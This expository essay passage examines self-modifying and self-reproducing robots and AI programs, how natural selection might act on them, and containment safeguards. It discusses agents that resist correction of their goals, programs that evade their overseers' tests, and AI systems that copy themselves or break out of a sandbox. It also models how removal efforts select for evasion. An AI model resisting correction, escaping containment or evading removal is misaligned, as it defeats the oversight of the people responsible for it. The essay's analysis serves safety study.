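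A robot's owners can take the simpler option of never letting it replace the proof checker. Each new controller must then come with a proof that it keeps the robot within bounds, and the same checker examines every proof. The system doesn't have to prove that the checker is reliable, because the owners trust it, just as they trust arithmetic. This prevents the robot from ever improving its own standards of proof, but few warehouse owners would need it to.

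### When a rational agent keeps its goals

An agent that understands what self-modification would do to it may not want to change its goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this is true. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will use next. A policy is a rule that selects an action based on everything that has happened so far. The model deliberately exaggerates what real machines can do by letting the agent make any change to itself at any time.

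The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, and later steps count less by a factor γ (gamma). If the average utility per step is u, the total is:

u + γu + γ²u + … = u/(1 - γ)

Suppose a robot's utility is 1 when it is at the lamp and 0 when it isn't, and γ is 0.9. With its present goal, it expects to spend 80% of its time at the lamp, which is worth 0.8/0.1 = 8. It discovers that it could make its utility function always give 1. It would then have no reason to look for the lamp and would be there only 10% of the time.

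Everitt and colleagues compare three ways an agent could evaluate this change:

| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Value if it keeps its goal | Value if it changes its goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have then | 8 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming its behaviour won't change | 8 | 8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for the change in behaviour | 8 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

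The hedonistic agent is the most worrying, because in the worst case it would care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, and might be hard to stop. The ignorant agent might damage itself because it sees no difference. For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues prove that if its initial policy is optimal, every policy it later chooses for itself will perform equally well as measured by its original utility function. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that an agent modifies itself only if it strictly gains from doing so. The new proof also covers agents that modify themselves when they neither gain nor lose by it.

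The result has both benefits and drawbacks for the owners. A realistic agent keeps its original goal even if the owners specified it wrongly, and it will resist their attempts to correct the mistake. If it is supposed to learn its goal gradually from people, it may prefer to stop learning so that it keeps its current goal. It may also stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers its expected utility.

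### Changes that no agent chooses

The proof relies on a realistic agent comparing its options and rejecting a bad change because it predicts that the change would lead to less utility. Random mutation happens without this comparison, so if a fault changes a weight from 0.5 to -0.5, nothing in the robot evaluates the new weight first, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the change to be harmless. Everitt and colleagues state that they consider only changes the agent makes to itself, not those made by anyone or anything else.

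One of their examples distinguishes self-modification from changes caused by outside events. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has modified itself, because its own action caused the damage. A realistic rover that understood the danger would steer around the rock. If a particle from space flips a bit in the same computer, the rover has made no choice, and its goals can't protect it at that moment. They could only have led it to prepare beforehand, for example by keeping error-correcting memory switched on.

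Most evolved robots can't even do that. The two-wheeled robot has no utility function and predicts nothing. Its fitness score exists only in the owners' test, so the robot has no goal to preserve, and the owners have to provide the checksums and backups. The theorem mostly doesn't cover ordinary learning either. Everitt and colleagues count a standard learning algorithm as following one fixed policy, even as its behaviour changes, because the rule that turns experience into behaviour stays the same.

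Goal preservation could work against the owners of a realistic agent if a mutation altered its utility function without damaging its ability to plan. The agent always evaluates changes by its present utility function, so it would judge all later changes by the altered one and resist its owners' attempts to restore the original.

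## Robots and programs that reproduce

If a single robot's goal changes for the worse and it resists repair, its owners can still cut its power. The problem is bigger if the robot has already reproduced, because its offspring may have the same goal. The argument's last premise, that changes which escape the bounds persist and spread, is most plausible for robots and programs that reproduce. Even then, a bad change spreads only if offspring inherit it and something favours the robots that have it.

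### What natural selection requires

Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI. Individuals must differ (variation), some kinds must leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction), and offspring must resemble their parents (heredity).

Suppose a warehouse has 100 robots, and 10 of them drive faster because their neural networks have larger weights. Each month the owners replace the whole fleet, making two copies of every fast robot and one of every slow one. After one month 20 of the 110 robots are fast (18%), and after two months 40 of 130 are (31%). If all the robots had the same weights, there would be no faster ones to copy more often. If the owners copied every robot equally often, the share of fast robots would stay at 10%. And if each new robot got random weights, copying the fast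 ones more often would have no effect on their share.

A single self-modifying robot doesn't meet these conditions. It runs one set of weights at a time, and each new set replaces the last instead of competing with it. A flipped weight can stay in the robot's memory for years, but it can't become more common.

Neural networks can evolve inside a single robot if it stores several versions of its network, tests them and copies the best. They can also evolve across a fleet whose robots learn separately, if the owners regularly copy the most successful networks to the other robots. No robot has to build another in either case.

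Even programs that copy themselves with mutations may not evolve much. *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) describes tests of self-copying programs that had arisen without a designer. The researchers started ten populations from each program and let them evolve for 1,000 generations to measure how much faster they could copy themselves. How much a program could improve depended on how its copying code worked, not on its initial speed. In a further experiment, the programs could also evolve the ability to do simple logic calculations, but most populations did not.

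Boudry and Friederich also treat natural selection as a matter of degree, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In the clearest cases, changes are small and undirected, and each individual inherits from only one or two parents. Robots that share useful updates across a fleet, or that engineers redesign from scratch, are less clear cases. The more people direct the changes and the selection, the less an owner can infer about the robots from what evolution does to wild animals.

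### Breeders and ecosystems

In a breeder setting, people decide which variants reproduce, while in an ecosystem setting variants reproduce on their own and which ones survive depends on circumstances. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew this distinction in *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 article in the journal PNAS. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that it matches the one he and Friederich made between domesticated and feral AI. An animal goes feral when people no longer control its breeding. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates.

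Nearly all evolving systems in robotics and AI are in breeder settings. This includes the Darwin Gödel Machine, because people chose the programming tests its agents had to pass. Müller and colleagues think such systems are moving closer to an ecosystem, but Boudry replies that no agent in them has ever reproduced outside the test people set.

The standard example of a digital ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without anyone scoring them. Parasites evolved, followed by parasites that exploited those parasites. Tierra has stayed inside the computers that run it, so it shows what unsupervised selection can produce, but not that such programs could survive elsewhere.

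Some systems fall between an ecosystem and a breeding program. Ofria's programs copied themselves, as organisms in an ecosystem do, while he deleted the fast copiers, as a breeder would. This combination caused his difficulties, because any program that got past his test could then multiply without his approval.

A breeder setting isn't necessarily safe. Boudry and Friederich give the example of an army that selects AI systems for lethality, much as people have bred dogs to fight. Breeders can also be fooled, as GenProg's users were by broken programs with perfect scores. But breeders can refuse to copy a variant once they notice the problem, whereas in an ecosystem people would have to find every copy to stop it.

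### Controlling where robots are born

Eiben and colleagues describe robot evolution as "second order engineering", because people build a system that then builds the robots. They identify three risks.

The multiplication risk is that robots reproduce so fast that they use up space, energy or raw materials, even though each robot might be harmless, like a single locust. The maladaptation risk is that robots become good at their task in a way that hurts people, for example by dismantling houses to get stone. The domination risk is that robots become so much more capable or reliable than people that they end up arranging people's lives, as parents do for children. People would lose some of their freedom to decide, even if nobody was physically harmed.

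The maladaptation risk has good evidence behind it, at least in software, where selection has often produced behaviour that scored well but that nobody wanted. The multiplication risk depends on machines that don't exist yet. The domination risk is much more speculative, and Eiben and colleagues offer no experiment that shows it. But they argue convincingly that robots wouldn't need human intelligence to be dangerous, since ants and wasps achieve a great deal together without it.

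The main proposed safeguard is to let robots reproduce only in a central facility. Its staff could count the robots, limit how many are built per day, test each one before release and switch off production. A population of ten robots that doubled every month would reach about 41,000 in a year. A facility that builds ten robots a day would add at most 3,650 in the same time, however well the robots were adapted to reproducing. Switching off production only prevents new robots from being built, so the owners also need a way to stop the robots already at work.

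They also suggest predicting where evolution is heading, using detailed records of what the robots sense and do. They concede that nobody can yet model this well, and that it may never be fully possible. But like a weather forecast, a prediction can be useful without being exact. A third measure is to give the robots goals that are safe for people, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls value loading. For example, the designers could try to make robots whose goals don't include reproducing outside the centre.

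Eiben and colleagues admit that robots could evolve ways around these controls. They think robots are very unlikely to find another way to reproduce, but propose controlling the supply of some essential ingredient to prevent it. They consider it more realistic that robots would stop sharing their data, and propose dealing with this by fitting every robot with a data recorder like an aircraft's. Built-in values can also mutate, so the centre would have to check them in every newborn robot.

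People's feelings are another weakness. If staff become fond of robots with big eyes or endearing sounds, they may give them extra energy, let them reproduce or hesitate to switch them off. As long as people spare the robots they like, likeable features will become more common, even if the robots don't plan it. Some people may also come to see evolving robots as a form of life and object to switching them off on moral grounds.

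Eiben and colleagues judge whether such measures are enough by using a test of "meaningful human control" from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. The system must behave in line with human interests (tracking), and at least one person must understand how it works and why it matters morally (tracing). Eiben and colleagues add that people must be able to monitor it. They think their measures would largely satisfy the tracking condition but not yet tracing, because nobody understands well enough how robot evolution unfolds.

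This test doesn't require anyone to predict each robot, but it does require somebody who can take responsibility. That matters because the designers of the process may not know what it will produce several generations later. Robots have one advantage over animals, which is that staff can inspect a genotype and destroy it before anyone builds the body. Inspection works well for a genotype of two weights, but for one with billions, staff would have to rely on tests.

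### Withholding the materials for copies

The main attraction of self-copying machines is that their numbers can grow without a central factory, so relying on one gives up that advantage. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019), Ellery and Eiben considered how to keep it safely. They imagined a machine that would copy itself on the Moon, mostly from local materials, to build infrastructure there. They calculated that if each machine built two more per generation, there would be about 2 million after 13 generations.

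They list six safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Build every machine in central factories | Self-copying | Loses most of the benefit |
| Supply salt only from Earth | Further copying, if deliveries stop | Would not work on Mars |
| Supply tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from one lunar site | Further copying, if supply stops | The site becomes a bottleneck |
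| Fix the weights of the neural networks | Learning on the job | Circuits may need small adjustments after manufacture |
| Stop machines transmitting to one another | Pooling of computing power | Machines can't warn each other of faults |
| Use error-correcting codes when copying | Inherited mutations | May only slow evolution |

Ellery and Eiben reject central factories as impractical and rely mainly on error correction and the two supply limits. Without the sodium and chlorine in salt, the machines couldn't make some of the magnets their motors need. Existing machines would keep working, but they couldn't reproduce once their stocks ran out.

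Withholding materials is harder to evade than a command to stop. A mutation in a controller might make a machine ignore the command, but it can't create the sodium that the machine's body needs. The lineage would have to steal salt, hoard it or evolve a body that needs none, which would probably take many coordinated changes. Programs are harder to control this way, because they need only computers and electricity, which are available almost everywhere.

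Ellery and Eiben also suggest limiting the number of generations. Suppose every machine carries a counter that starts at 5 and drops by one with each generation, and new machines inherit the current value. If each machine builds two others per generation, the population triples each time and stops growing at 3^5, or 243. Because the counter could mutate, they would store it in several places and use the majority value.

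Another of their ideas is to make the design so fragile that any mutation stops a machine from reproducing. A mutant could then never pass on its mutation. Such fragility would be hard to guarantee, since the designers would have to rule out every mutation that leaves a machine able to reproduce.

They argue that partial control is more dangerous than none because it gives people an illusion of control. This is a fair warning to owners who rely on a single safeguard, but it goes too far as a general rule. A limit of 243 machines helps owners even if they can't control what each machine does, because they know how many they may have to find.

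### Does breeding for intelligence weaken control?

The recent dispute in PNAS goes back to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), in which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies will subject AI systems to natural selection, because there will be many systems and developers will copy the features of the more successful ones. Since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures and allows altruism only in special circumstances, he expects advanced AI to become selfish and seek power.

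Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions cover any selection, including selection by a farmer. The tendency towards selfishness comes from blind selection, where nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions, but people have bred many of them to be gentle and obedient, often by killing the aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems that reproduced without supervision could be a grave danger.

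This reply shows that selection need not produce selfishness. It leaves open whether breeders can keep control of something they are making more intelligent, and *Evolvable AI* concentrates on this problem. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, animal breeders mostly selected traits that did not affect their ability to control reproduction. Breeding a cow to give more milk, for example, does not help it escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive them and escape.

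A formula from animal breeding makes the disagreement more precise. If breeders select only for ability and raise it by x standard deviations, skill at evading control rises by about rx standard deviations on average, where r is the correlation between the inherited parts of the two traits. With r = 0.3, raising ability by ten standard deviations would raise evasion by about three. Evasion would not change if r were zero, and the systems would become easier to control if r were negative. Müller and colleagues assume that r is positive, but neither side measures it.

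Boudry replies that chess programs have improved for decades and are no harder to control. He argues that a desire to dominate doesn't come with intelligence, but has to come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. But chess programs are a weak test of whether skill makes a system harder to control, because they can only choose legal moves, and no amount of skill gives them a way to escape. An agent that can write and run programs has far more ways to act, and greater skill makes more of them useful. Boudry's argument about motives is stronger, because being able to escape doesn't give a system a reason to do so, although it could still escape by accident or because escaping raises its score.

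The two sides also disagree about whether many separate users count as breeders. Some models have open weights, which anyone can download and change. Müller and colleagues argue that hobbyists, companies and criminals then select for different traits, including the ability to get past filters, and that this resembles an ecology more than a farm. Boudry replies that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders, who produced many different varieties. If a criminal selects a program for its ability to attack computers, Boudry regards the result as intended harm, not blind evolution.

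That is a reasonable way to classify the cause, but it hardly matters to a warehouse owner whose robots have been attacked, because the owner still can't control the program. People in general may control which variants reproduce even though no particular person or government can stop the program.

Boudry condensed his case into a commentary for PNAS, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in July with *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They argue that breeding can go wrong even when people fully control it, because people can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that deception gives a system leverage over people, which could help it gain the ability to reproduce. They want regulators to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, since some experts think society could collapse.

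Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that people will probably have to judge AI by its behaviour, but notes that dog breeders judged dogs that way for thousands of years without understanding genes. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a rare failure in a widely copied network is present in every copy, whereas a dog with a rare and dangerous temper is a single animal. A warehouse robot that rarely escapes might pass its trial, and its owners might then install its network in the whole fleet.

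Boudry argues that language models only imitate deception. A moth with misleading wing patterns leaves more offspring because it fools predators, but fooling people gives a model no comparable reproductive advantage. He considers deception truly Darwinian only if it is heritable and spreads over many generations because it helps the deceivers reproduce. Ofria's programs meet this standard, since those that stopped copying during his test left more descendants than those that didn't, without any intention to mislead him. This supports Boudry's view that deception doesn't require a desire to deceive, but it also shows that a person who decides which programs to delete can accidentally select for deception.

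Boudry also objects to planning only for the worst case, because delaying a useful technology can lead to deaths. He blames such caution for air pollution deaths in countries that avoided nuclear power. But he endorses the authors' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. The dispute is therefore mostly about how soon such agents could exist and how much harm they would do.

### Self-copying in tests and outside them

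Müller and colleagues cite two experiments as evidence that the danger is near. In one, AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. In the other, they made unauthorised copies by exploiting security weaknesses in other computers. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that these abilities did not result from evolution, but argue that a system that can copy itself could start to evolve if its copies inherited changes.

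It is much easier for a program to copy itself in a test than to sustain a population outside one. Researchers provide the computers in a test and decide when it ends. Outside, a copy of a large model needs a powerful machine that belongs to someone else, who may notice the copy and delete it. Whether a population lasts depends on R, the average number of working copies that each copy makes before it disappears. If R is 0.9, 1,000 copies dwindle to about 120 in 20 generations, while if R is 1.1, they grow to about 6,700. An experiment can show that copying is possible without showing whether R would be above 1 in ordinary computer networks, where administrators try to lower it.

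Readers who commented on Boudry's second essay raised an incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One reader described it as functional self-preservation and replication. The incident is strong evidence that isolation can fail, but weaker evidence of an ecosystem, which would also require copies that persist, differ from one another and pass on the differences that help them spread.

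Physical robots are much further than programs from reproducing on their own. In Winfield's account of evolutionary robotics, people still design the replicator (the thing that gets copied) by hand. A robot's neural network could spread far more easily than its body, for instance by installing itself on other robots of the same model.

### Five signs of an evolving lineage

Regulators who want to prevent an ecosystem need to recognise when one is forming. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes checking the whole system for five properties, not only assessing how capable its model is. The table applies them to two cases: a fleet of learning robots whose owners copy the best network each month, and a program that installs itself on robots without permission, sometimes changing in the process.

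| Property | Fleet that its owners update | Program that spreads by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Makes copies without people | No | Yes |
| Copies keep earlier changes | Yes | Yes |
| Something produces variation | Yes, learning | Yes, changes during copying |
| Something favours some variants | Yes, the owners' score | Yes, speed of spreading and avoiding removal |
| Can act on the outside world | Yes, in the warehouse | Yes, through every robot it reaches |

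The fleet has four of the five properties, so counting them isn't enough. Copying without human involvement is the property that turns a breeder setting into an ecosystem. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but their short letter gives no scale for most of the properties. Owners can easily measure such copying by counting the copies that start without a person's approval, and the limit should be zero.

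Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records listing every version of an agent's instructions, memory, tools and added weights. Investigators could then trace a bad trait to its origin and find the other copies that inherited it. The proposal builds on *Evolvable AI*, which suggests treating variants of a model as genetic material. The Living Library's entry on the article, which reproduces part of the abstract, lists two other proposals, to restrict replication and to change selection pressures so that they work against deception.

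Before release, Rana and Singh would require that an agent can't obtain computing power or deploy itself without supervision, and that it passes shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions. Every variant would also need a digital signature that the developers can revoke. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a particular file. If a fixed component in each robot blocks any file without a valid signature, a network with even one altered weight won't start until the owners approve it.

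Having each robot run only networks signed with the owners' key would stop mutated copies from spreading through their fleet, as long as the key stays secret and the network can't alter the component that checks signatures. It can't stop a copy from running on somebody else's computer. A learning robot's weights also change after the check, so the owners would have to sign each new version before they let other robots use it.

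### When containment breeds evasion

Müller and colleagues warn that if these precautions fail and self-copying programs escape, trying to remove them could make the problem worse. Unless every copy is removed, the attempt favours variants that can avoid removal, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

A simple model shows how fast this could happen. It starts with a million programs, one of which can evade a cull. Each cull removes 99% of the others and none of the evaders. The survivors then all multiply at the same rate until there are a million programs again, and their copies inherit the ability or inability to evade.

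| Cull | Evaders left | Others left | Total left | Share of evaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 10,000 | 10,001 | 0.01% |
| Second | 100 | 9,999 | 10,099 | 1% |
| Third | 9,902 | 9,901 | 19,803 | 50% |
| Fourth | 500,000 | 5,000 | 505,000 | 99% |

Each cull multiplies the ratio of evaders to others by 100. The ratio starts at one to a million, so after three culls it is about one to one. If each cull removed only 90% of the others, the ratio would grow tenfold each time, and it would take six culls for evaders to make up about half of the programs. A harsher cull selects more strongly for evasion, although it leaves fewer programs in total.

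The people in charge would get very little warning. After the second cull they would find 10,099 survivors, only 1% more than if there were no evaders. After the third they would find about twice as many as expected, and after the fourth about 50 times as many.

The model's result assumes, among other things, that an evader exists at the start. If each program independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being an evader, a population of a million has about a 63% chance of containing at least one, but a population of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance. Acting early therefore helps a great deal, provided that mutation doesn't produce new evaders later.

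For the takeover to happen this quickly, the evaders also have to survive every cull and copy themselves as fast as the others. If evading made them regrow half as fast, each round would multiply the ratio of evaders to others by 50 instead of 100. They would make up about 11% of the population after the third round and 86% after the fourth, which delays the takeover by only one round. A bigger handicap could prevent it. Evaders that regrew at less than a hundredth of the others' rate would become a smaller share of the population each round, even with the culls.

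The most important assumption is that the survivors can multiply again. If they couldn't, three culls would leave only about two programs, one of them an evader. People who can't find every copy should therefore try to prevent new ones, for example by fixing the weakness that lets a program enter other computers. Müller and colleagues want humans to have absolute central control over the reproduction of AI systems, but even incomplete control can shrink a population if it keeps R below 1.

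The model also assumes that the cull never changes. Boudry expects an arms race instead, as with computer viruses. Some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, but defenders study the new versions and update their software long before every computer is infected. This has gone on for decades without what he considers a true catastrophe. He concedes that feral AI would probably be very hard to eliminate, but expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt it down. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

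The comparison shows that people can live with replicators they can't eliminate, though not without harm. It is less informative about replicators that evolve because, as he and Friederich point out, most computer viruses copy themselves without any source of mutation. People write most of the improvements, so the pace of the arms race has depended largely on virus writers and defenders. A program that could redesign itself between attempts to remove it might adapt faster than any past virus, but defenders with similar AI tools might also respond faster.

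Imperfect containment can work. Smallpox is the only infectious human disease that people have eradicated, and they did it without vaccinating everyone. Health workers broke the chains of infection before the virus could evolve a way around the vaccine.

For physical robots, regrowth is the step that owners can most easily prevent. The first cull would reduce a million robots to about 10,000, and the survivors would need roughly 990,000 new bodies to restore their numbers. Each body would need parts that only people can supply at present. But if the trait for evasion is in the network, the network could spread it without new bodies by copying itself to robots that people have already built.
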